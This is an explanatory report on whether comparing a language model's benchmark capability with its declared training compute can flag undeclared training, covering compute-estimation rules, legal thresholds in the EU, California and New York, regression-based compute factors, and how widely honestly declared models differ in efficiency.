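# How much language models trained with the same compute differ in capability, and where to set thresholds for flagging undeclared training

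## Why compare a model's capability with its declared training compute?

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the total is called the model's training compute. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

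Several laws now impose duties on developers of models whose training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP, and some researchers have discussed international agreements that would cap training compute. Such rules rely heavily on declared compute, the figure that the developer reports to a regulator, a treaty body or the public. Nobody can determine this figure by inspecting the finished model, but anyone with access to the model can test its capability. Models with more training compute have generally been more capable, so a model that performs far better than its declared compute would predict may have had undeclared training, meaning training compute that the developer left out of the declaration, or it may just be well made. The usefulness of the comparison depends on how widely capability varies among honestly declared models with the same training compute.

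### How developers count training compute

For most language models a developer can estimate training compute from two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network that training sets. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the network processes during training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and in about twice that much work while the training algorithm computes how to correct the parameters. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

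training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Researchers often write this as 6ND. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives it as an approximation for some large dense transformers. The transformer is the standard architecture for language models, and a dense one uses every parameter on every token. Sparse models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the estimate has to count only those. The annex applies the formula to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in European law is about 130 times as much (own arithmetic).

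Models that differ greatly in size and training data can have similar compute totals. Another model in the same annex has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its compute is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Three more models fall between 1.5 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP: one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, one with 2.5 billion trained on 12 trillion, and one with 2.6 billion trained on about 10 trillion. Their similar compute does not imply that they are equally capable.

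The other common estimate multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the European Commission assumes that the chips achieved half their peak and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate is proportional to the assumed share, so at 35% the same chip time would give 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP (own arithmetic).

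Developers know their own utilisation better than outsiders do, but the Commission still allows them a margin of error. It accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.17 × 10^25 (own arithmetic), which is above the legal threshold. Even if someone could measure a discrepancy that small between capability and declared compute, it would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

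A developer can also follow the European Commission's counting rules exactly and still release a model whose capability owes a good deal to compute outside the declaration. To decide whether a model belongs in the strictest European class, the Commission counts "cumulative" compute, which includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers may leave out three other uses of compute that can improve a model: training a parent model used in distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one), exploratory research that led to more efficient training techniques, and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a system's answers.

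### Benchmarks, and why scores rise with compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The tasks might be multiple-choice exam questions, mathematics problems with known answers, or programming tasks that a computer can check by running the code. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. Because every model faces the same tasks, scores are comparable between models from different developers, at least when the testing conditions match.

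With more compute, a developer can train a network with more parameters, on more tokens, or both. More parameters let the network store more facts and finer regularities, and more tokens give it more examples to learn them from. As a result, it predicts text more accurately. Predicting the next line of a proof or a program often requires some grasp of the subject, so a network that predicts better also tends to answer more benchmark questions correctly. This connection is loose because it depends on what the training text contained and what the developer did after training, and it disappears when a test is so hard that every model guesses or so easy that every model gets nearly full marks. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

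Fitting a curve to many models' scores against their training compute gives a baseline, the score to expect at each level of compute. A model's residual is how far its score is above or below that curve.

### Where the law requires a figure

The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus amended the act in 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the provision as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The same article directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technical developments, such as better algorithms, make that necessary.

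A provider whose model meets the threshold, or who learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The notification must give the compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it. Since developers allocate computing resources well in advance, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run starts, and the duty to notify may arise at that point. The provider then has continuing obligations to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These obligations give a developer expecting to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP some reason to report 9 × 10^24, but the possibility of a fine is a reason not to. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose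 models since 2 August 2026.

Two American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by leaving out post-training, the stages that come after the main run. The statute, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definition needs updating.

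A New York State Senate bill repealed the 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and replaced it with a new article. The amended law, as quoted in the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, again defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "large" frontier developer as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

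International limits are still proposals. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider a future agreement that might forbid training runs above some FLOP threshold, and note that the most powerful systems of 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three example policy goals, one of which is to keep total training compute below an agreed level, because the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. They assume that well-resourced states would be the ones trying to evade such a limit. This makes verification harder than under domestic regulation, because a state that cheats can also hide data centres and silence witnesses.

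### From a high score to a suspicion

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and its model scores as well as an average model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The model then has a compute factor of 5, meaning that an average developer would have needed five times the declared compute to reach that score. This report tests whether a large enough factor points to undeclared training, which in this case might amount to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

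The trouble is that the factor mixes two things. If "efficiency" stands for how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute, relative to the average, then

compute factor = efficiency × (true compute ÷ declared compute)

This is a simplification, since it treats efficiency as a multiplier that stays the same at every scale. But it shows that the tester has only one observed number from which to infer two unknowns, the developer's efficiency and its actual compute. A factor of 5 is equally consistent with a developer of average efficiency that used five times the compute it declared, an honest developer that was five times as efficient as the average, or one that was two and a half times as efficient and declared half of its compute.

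There are four main rivals to the suspicious reading:

- The developer may have found more efficient methods, such as a better architecture or cleaner data, and so needed less compute for the same result.
- It may have used distillation, and so acquired capability for which somebody else's training run had paid.
- It may have trained specifically on material that resembles the benchmark, or on the benchmark's own questions, so that the score overstates what the model can do.
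- The figures may simply be wrong, whether the compute estimate, the reported score or both.

The comparison still attracts interest because it requires only a declared compute figure, access to the model and a baseline built from other models. Inspectors do not need to enter a data centre or see any code. If the model is publicly released, they can test it without the suspected party's agreement.

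Despite that, two prominent lists of ways to check compliance don't include comparing a model's capability with its declared compute. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, from satellite imagery to chips that report their own use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. It proposes six layers of verification, which use chips, external monitoring devices and people. The paper also allows for weaker supplementary evidence, such as open-source information, and a capability comparison would fit there. Neither list therefore gives a number for how far above expectation a model must score before anyone investigates.

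Scher and Thiergart come closer when they discuss states testing each other's models, for instance to confirm that capabilities are advancing slowly. They note that the tester has to be sure it is testing the right model. The same difficulty applies to checking declared compute, because a good score from one model can't verify the declaration for another.

The European Commission considers a similar question in reverse, which is whether a model with admittedly high training compute has low capability. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks such providers for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises them to add details such as the architecture and the numbers of parameters and training examples.

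If a model seems too capable for its declared compute, the Commission can instead designate it as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities or impact. The criteria for this, in the annex reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, include parameters, data and compute. The Commission could therefore impose the heavier duties without showing that anyone had misreported anything. A treaty that capped training compute would not offer this alternative, because the violation would be the training run itself.

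### Two ways to be wrong

To turn the comparison into a rule, a regulator has to choose an anomaly threshold, the compute factor above which it flags a model for further questions. Any threshold can lead to two kinds of error.

| | The developer declared all its training compute | The developer left some out |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor above the threshold: flagged** | False alarm: an honest developer comes under suspicion | Violation detected |
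| **Factor at or below the threshold: not flagged** | Honest developer left alone | Missed violation |

The false-positive rate is the share of honestly declared models that end up in the top-left cell. The detection probability is the share of models with undeclared training of a given size that end up in the top-right cell. How many flagged models are real violations depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all released models that involve undeclared training.

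False alarms fall mainly on unusually efficient developers. An inefficient developer is more likely to leave out compute without being flagged. If its methods extract half as much from each operation as the average, and it declares half of the compute it used, the two effects cancel, so the compute factor is 1 and the model sits on the baseline (own arithmetic). Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer efficient developers but lets larger undeclared runs through. At a threshold of 5, a developer of average efficiency could leave out four-fifths of its training compute without being flagged.

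## How is a model's distance from the compute trend calculated?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) developed a method that can also be used to calculate compute factors. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they used it to study how much of the difference between language models comes from compute and how much from developers' private techniques. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Each model has a compute estimate from the 6ND formula and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that spans many academic subjects.

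### From a score to a compute factor

A model that knows nothing will still get some multiple-choice questions right. With four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average. The first step is therefore to rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero and full marks count as one:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (1 − guessing score)

On a four-option test, a raw score of 55% becomes 40%, and 70% becomes 60%.

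The second step converts the corrected score, p, to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 40% has −0.41, and a score of 60% has +0.41. Because percentages stop at 0 and 100, scores plotted against the logarithm of compute tend to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Converting the scores to log-odds turns that curve into a straight line. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) relies on the same S-shape. Mertens and colleagues also tried two lopsided versions of the curve and got very similar results.

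The third step is the regression, which fits this equation to all the models at once:

log-odds = β0 + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

Here β0 is a constant and β is the slope, the gain in log-odds associated with each tenfold increase in compute. Models from the same period share a period effect, and models from the same developer share a developer effect. A model's residual is the part of its log-odds that the equation doesn't explain. The equation is fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. The estimated slope for the full sample is 0.789.

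A residual in log-odds means little to a regulator, so the last step restates it as compute. Take a model with a positive residual, and ask how much compute an average model, one with a residual of zero but the same period and developer effects, would have needed to match it. If the answer is M times the declared compute, then

β0 + β × log10(M × compute) + effects = β0 + β × log10(compute) + effects + residual

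The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log10(M × compute) equals log10(M) + log10(compute). The constant, the effects and the compute term then cancel, which leaves β × log10(M) = residual, and so

M = 10^(residual ÷ β)

Mertens and colleagues derive this for the period effects and note that the same steps work for developers and individual models.

If the baseline predicts a corrected score of 40% and the model gets 60%, the residual is 0.405 − (−0.405) = 0.81. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.03, and 10^1.03 is about 11, so an average model would have needed about 11 times the declared compute to get 60% (own arithmetic).

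Ruan and colleagues had already expressed a model's capability in a similar way, as the compute that a chosen model family, Meta's Llama 2, would need to match it. They fitted the slope within that family, whose members share a training recipe, and within single families compute and capability were closely related. An inspector could do the same, but the factor would then measure distance from Meta's 2023 methods rather than from average practice.

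### Why the slope matters so much

The exponent is the residual divided by the slope, so modest changes in the slope have large effects on the result. Mertens and colleagues report slopes for four groups of models. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations, using each slope in the example above. They hold the 20-point gap fixed, although in practice a new baseline would also change the predicted score.

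| Models in the regression | Number | Slope (standard error) | Corrected score after ten times the compute, starting from 40% | Compute factor for scoring 60% when the baseline predicts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 59% | 11 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 62% | 8 |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 67% | 5 |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 52% | 54 |

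Among the larger models, ten times the compute raises a score of 40% only to 52%, so reaching 60% takes far more than that. Halving the slope squares the factor by which compute must increase for the same gain in score. If the model in the example had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, the full-sample slope would imply that a model of average efficiency needs about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match its score. The slope for large models would imply 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York (own arithmetic).

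The large-model slope is the natural choice near a legal threshold, since the models there are large, but it is estimated from only 61 models. Two standard errors either side of 0.467 give a range of 0.235 to 0.699, over which the compute factor for the same 20-point gap falls from about 2,800 to 14. Over the corresponding range for the full sample, it falls from about 100 to 5 (own arithmetic). A rule that flags models above a factor of 10 therefore also has to specify the slope, because otherwise two competent analysts could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold.

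Some of the flatness among large models may come from errors in the compute estimates. Developers of large proprietary models often don't publish parameter or token counts, and for 16 models Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Random errors in compute scatter the points sideways, which makes the fitted line flatter than the true relationship. A line that is too flat inflates every compute factor calculated from it. Their main conclusions held when they left out these 16 models.

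### Scores close to the ceiling or the floor

The residual stops being useful on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, because even a very large undeclared run would hardly move the score. At the full-sample slope, ten times the compute raises a score of 40% to 59%, but a score of 97% to only 98.6% (own arithmetic).

Log-odds compensate by stretching the scale near the top, but this also magnifies the noise. On a test of 200 questions with no guessing, one more correct answer raises the compute factor by about 6% for a model that had 100 right, but multiplies it by nearly 8 for a model that had 198 right (own arithmetic). Near the top, one lucky answer or one question that leaked into the training data could therefore be enough to get a model flagged. A model that answers all 200 correctly has infinite log-odds, so its compute factor can't be calculated.

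The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100%, because benchmarks contain faulty questions. *Included benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI models, rescales such results so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. A raw score of 40% then becomes about 70% (own arithmetic). An analyst who didn't know about the errors would mistake a model near the test's limit for a middling one.

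Scores near the bottom of a benchmark's range cause a similar problem. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, and Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat random guessing on it. Some did worse than guessing because they misinterpreted the question format. After correction for guessing, a score at or below the guessing level is zero or negative, so it has no log-odds. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. A single benchmark therefore gives usable residuals only over a limited range of compute, and models soon improve past that range. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually saturates in one to three years.

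### One benchmark or a composite

The usual remedy is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which gives each model a single number for general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the idea behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

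expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope, α, determines how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty. Going from an expected 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Since the fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, two models' capabilities can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

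The index currently draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models with only very low or very high scores. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to these two. Epoch AI does not use training compute to fit the index. If it did, comparing ECI with compute would be partly circular.

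Capability plays the same role in the formula as log-odds do in the regression, so an analyst can regress ECI directly on log10(compute). The residual is then in ECI points. Dividing it by the number of ECI points gained per tenfold increase in compute gives an exponent, and 10 raised to that exponent is the compute factor.

Each ECI value comes with a 90% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, Epoch AI gives 133.1, with an interval from 128.6 to 135.6. How much compute those seven points represent depends on the slope. ECI rises by 15.2 points from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and by 13.6 points from the 8-billion to the 405-billion version of Llama 3.1. If Meta trained both sizes in each family on the same number of tokens, the slope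 is about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3's interval would then span a factor of 3 in compute at the Llama 2 slope and nearly 8 at the Llama 3.1 slope (own arithmetic). Small, early models have much wider intervals, for example almost 18 points for the smallest model in Meta's first Llama family.

Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty when they estimated how fast training methods improve. Their slope for Llama 3.1 was 0.12 units of capability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two earlier Llama families, and they could not explain why it was lower. Their central estimate of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability was fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, depending on which family's slope they used.

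The choice of test also affects which models are flagged. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, while several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. A regulator who relied on the software test alone would therefore scrutinise Anthropic more closely. A composite index reduces this effect, but it can give a low value to a highly specialised model, so a developer who put undeclared compute into one narrow skill might escape notice. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for benchmarks, which makes the index overrate their models. It adds that values shift slightly whenever it refits the index, so a model close to the anomaly threshold could cross it without being retested.

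### Adjusting for release date and developer

Training methods improve, so a recent model should outscore an older one with the same compute. An analyst who ignored release dates would flag new models mostly because of this progress. In the regression of Mertens and colleagues, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.692 log-odds higher than comparable models from the first, October 2022 to September 2023. Given the regression's slope, that difference equals the effect of 7.5 times as much compute. Suppose the prediction of 40% in the earlier example came from a baseline for the first period, but the model was released in the last period. Ordinary progress would then account for most of its elevenfold excess, and its compute factor relative to its contemporaries would be about 1.4 (own arithmetic).

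The adjustment assumes that progress raises the whole line without changing its slope. Mertens and colleagues checked this by allowing a separate slope for each period. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.160 higher in the last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using the steeper slope would still lower the compute factor in the example from 18 to 10 (own arithmetic).

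Adjusting for the developer is riskier, because the regression can't distinguish a developer that is always efficient from one that always under-declares. The adjustment is meant to keep a regulator from accusing consistently efficient firms again with every release. But if a firm declares one-fifth of its compute for every model, each score is higher than the declaration would predict by β × log10(5), or 0.55 log-odds at the full-sample slope. This excess is the same for every model, so the developer effect absorbs all of it. The firm appears five times as efficient as it is, and its models' residuals look normal.

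A firm that under-declares only occasionally would be easier to detect, but the developer adjustment still weakens the signal. If the firm has four models in the data and under-declares only the newest by a factor of five, its developer effect absorbs about a quarter of the excess, and the model's compute factor falls from 5 to about 3.3 (my calculation, with the slope held fixed). If a developer has its own effect but only one model in the data, that model's residual is always exactly zero. Mertens and colleagues gave separate effects to only ten major developers and grouped the rest by size, so a small firm that habitually under-declared could still stand out in their version.

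I would keep the developer effects because honest firms differ so much. The estimated effect for Microsoft, for example, is a factor of about 60 relative to small developers.

A regulator could instead report the developer effects separately and treat an unusually large one as a reason to ask the firm about its declarations as a whole.

### An average curve or an upper boundary

A least-squares baseline runs through the middle of the models, so a regulator still has to decide how far above it a model must score to be flagged. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead fit a quantile boundary, a curve with 98% of models below it at each level of compute. They meant it as a planning tool to show developers what score they can reach with a given amount of compute, but it also marks the scores that only 2% of models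 have exceeded.

The curve is again S-shaped, but the penalty for missing a point is lopsided. This penalty is called the pinball loss. If u is a model's score minus the height of the curve, and τ is the chosen share, then

loss = τ × u when the model is above the curve, and (1 − τ) × |u| when it is below

With τ at 0.98, a model one point above the curve costs 0.98 and a model one point below costs 0.02, or 49 times less. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above it and adds 0.02 for every model below it. The total stops falling when there are 49 models below for each one above, which puts 98% of them under the curve. Zhang and colleagues use a version with the corner at zero rounded off, because a smooth function is easier for a computer to minimise:

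loss = (1 ÷ κ) × ln(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1) × u

They set κ, which controls how sharp the corner is, to 50.

Their boundary for MMLU-Pro is at 56% at 10^24 FLOP, so a model with that much declared compute and a score of 60% would be above it. To get a compute factor, an analyst would find the compute at which the boundary reaches 60% and divide it by the declared compute. This factor is smaller than the factor an average curve would give, because the boundary compares the model with the most efficient 2% of its peers. If the boundary levels off below the model's score, the analyst can't calculate a factor.

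Unlike a single cut-off above an average line, an upper boundary does not assume the same spread of scores at every level of compute. However, its position depends heavily on the few best models, because only about two of every 100 models at a given scale lie above it. The data of Zhang and colleagues also include many models that different people made by further training the same base model, and each counts separately even though they share one compute figure. That figure covers only the base model's main training run, whereas European law requires a cumulative total. A good fit to the models used to set the boundary does not show that it will hold for later models.

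### Predicting compute from the score

When the data are noisy, predicting score from compute gives a different trend line from predicting compute from score. The first regression estimates the average score of models with a given compute. The second estimates the average compute of models with a given score, which can be compared directly with the declared compute. Models with high scores include some that had a lot of compute and others that had efficient developers or good luck, so their average compute is lower than the first regression line would suggest.

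The two methods agree if compute explains all of the variation in log-odds, and differ more the less it explains. Suppose it explains half, and a model whose declared compute equals the sample average scores 60% where the baseline predicts 40%. Dividing by the slope of 0.789 gives a factor of 11, as before. The reverse regression halves the exponent, from 1.03 to 0.51, and gives a factor of about 3 (own arithmetic). With an anomaly threshold of 5, only the first method would flag the model.

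The regression of score on compute is the right one for the compute factor as defined here. Dividing by its slope gives the compute an average developer would have needed to reach a model's score. The reverse regression, of compute on score, gives the compute that models with that score typically used. That seems closer to what an inspector wants to know, but it depends on which models are in the sample and ignores the declaration under investigation.

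Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the organisation estimates compute for models whose developers don't disclose it. Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves of score against compute on several benchmarks, then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The compute factor is the same kind of estimate divided by the declared compute. In early 2025 Epoch AI used benchmark scores to fill in the compute of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how scores relate to compute. A model whose compute was inferred from its score will fall close to the baseline however much compute its developer used, so including enough of these models would understate how much honest developers differ.

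## How far apart have models with the same training compute scored?

Models with honestly declared training vary enough that a compute factor of 6 is not rare. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and analysed those from ten large developers separately. Within that group, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into MMLU-Pro performance about 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release date. If the spread is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, one model in ten has a compute factor above the square root of 41, or about 6.4 (own arithmetic).

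The measured spread describes honest developers only if the compute data are roughly right. Mertens and colleagues estimated compute from published parameter and token counts where they could. If some developers had under-reported their compute, part of the spread would be due to undeclared training.

### How much of the variation compute explains

Developers with large budgets use more compute, and compute has grown over time, so how much variation a regression attributes to compute, release date or developer depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. Mertens and colleagues therefore use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the three factors in every possible order and averages how much each one increases the share of variation explained. They attribute the remaining variation to the individual model.

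| Models in the regression | Number | Compute, date and developer together | Compute alone | Individual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 53% | 32% | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 64% | 45% | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 68% | not stated | 32% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 61% | not stated | 39% |

In the full sample, the developer accounts for 14% of the variation, which leaves about 7% for the release date (own arithmetic). Mertens and colleagues give two ranges for the developer's share, 14 to 18% in their introduction and 14 to 34% in their results. The 34% figure can only come from one of the groups of 61 models. Among all 122 models from major developers, release date and developer together explain no more than about 19% of the variation (own arithmetic).

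These percentages depend on how widely compute varies in the sample. Here, models at the 95th percentile of compute had 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. If every model had the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation in scores, however strongly it affects capability. A regulator comparing models with the same declared compute therefore needs to know how much their scores vary.

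### The spread between individual models

At the full-sample slope, a 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to about 1.27 log-odds. Two models with the same compute and comparable developers and dates might then get corrected scores of 35% and 66% (own arithmetic).

The gap is wider in mathematics. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis for 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 186 times as efficient as those at the 10th. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. An anomaly threshold of 10 would therefore flag many more accurately declared models on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

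In their abstract, Mertens and colleagues write that a single firm can train two models that differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. They calculated this by pooling the residuals of all ten developers after subtracting each developer's average, so the figure describes the typical spread within a developer, and some firms' models may be much closer in efficiency. Only about a dozen of the 122 models lie beyond each of the two percentiles compared, so a few unusual releases could change the figure substantially.

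Some of the spread is also specific to the test. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, models' overall capability explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. The rest includes noise and specialised skill, which a composite index would partly average out. The spread in general capability at equal compute is therefore probably narrower than 41-fold, though nobody has published the equivalent figure for these models.

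### Differences between developers

The 41-fold gap excludes lasting differences between developers, which Mertens and colleagues measure by comparing each developer with the same reference group of small developers. The ranges below are this report's own calculations. They extend two standard errors either side of each estimate, with the slope held at 0.789.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Range |
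|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 0.9 to 24 |
| Google | 6.2 | 2 to 20 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 2 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 0.2 to 420 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 600 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 1,000 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 58 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 100 |
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 93 |

The largest factor, 61, compares Nvidia with the small developers. Among the ten named firms, the widest gap is about 27-fold, between DeepSeek and Nvidia (own calculation). For Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the ranges are so wide that the estimates are almost useless for judging efficiency. This is a problem for a regulator because these firms train some of the largest models and are among those most likely to be near a legal threshold.

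If a regulator doesn't adjust for the developer, differences between developers add to those between individual models, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41-fold to roughly 90-fold. This is our own calculation, which assumes that both kinds of difference are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and gives each developer equal weight.

A developer's factor may also fail to carry over from small models to large ones. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, with Nvidia as the reference. Nvidia had the highest factor in the full sample, but in this regression every other developer comes out more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia (calculated here from the published effects and slope). A gap that large can't be a real difference in engineering skill. The flat slope among large models magnifies any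 difference in scores, and the regression may include very few Nvidia models.

Developers of smaller models may be more efficient. In the data, developers whose models are ten times larger have a compute factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. Mertens and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the same proportional improvement is a smaller absolute gain for a small model, and experiments on small models are cheaper to repeat.

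### Why compute still dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, which seems at odds with a 41-fold spread. Those percentages come from only the best-scoring model in each of two periods. Compute accounts for 77% of the performance that the regression divides among factors for Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the leader in the last.

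Between these two models, the corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds. Greater compute added 2.9, general progress in methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the individual-model effect subtracted 1.3. The compute term is the largest because GPT-4.5 used an estimated nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the other model. For two models with the same declared compute, this term is zero, so any difference in score must come from the other three terms.

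The negative individual-model effect means that GPT-4.5 ranks much lower for efficiency within OpenAI's range than Llama 2 70B did within Meta's, by a factor of about 44 (own arithmetic). The most capable model can therefore have an ordinary or even low compute factor, and a capability test that compares scores with compute would not flag it.

All this depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices developers charge for using their models, gives 3.8 × 10^26. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5 log-odds, and the individual-model effect would shrink to about −0.5 (own arithmetic). The conclusion that compute drives progress at the frontier would still hold, but GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful.

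Efficiency has mattered more among models trained with less compute. Google's Flan-UL2 reached a corrected score of 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. When Mertens and colleagues include small developers, the least compute needed to score 15% falls by a factor of almost 8,000 over the period.

### Who is in the sample

The 809 models amount to far fewer than 809 independent observations. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company Hugging Face's public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, as in the data behind the quantile boundary, and Mertens and colleagues give each version its base model's token count. They found token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 leaderboard entries, an average of 3.6 per base model (own arithmetic).

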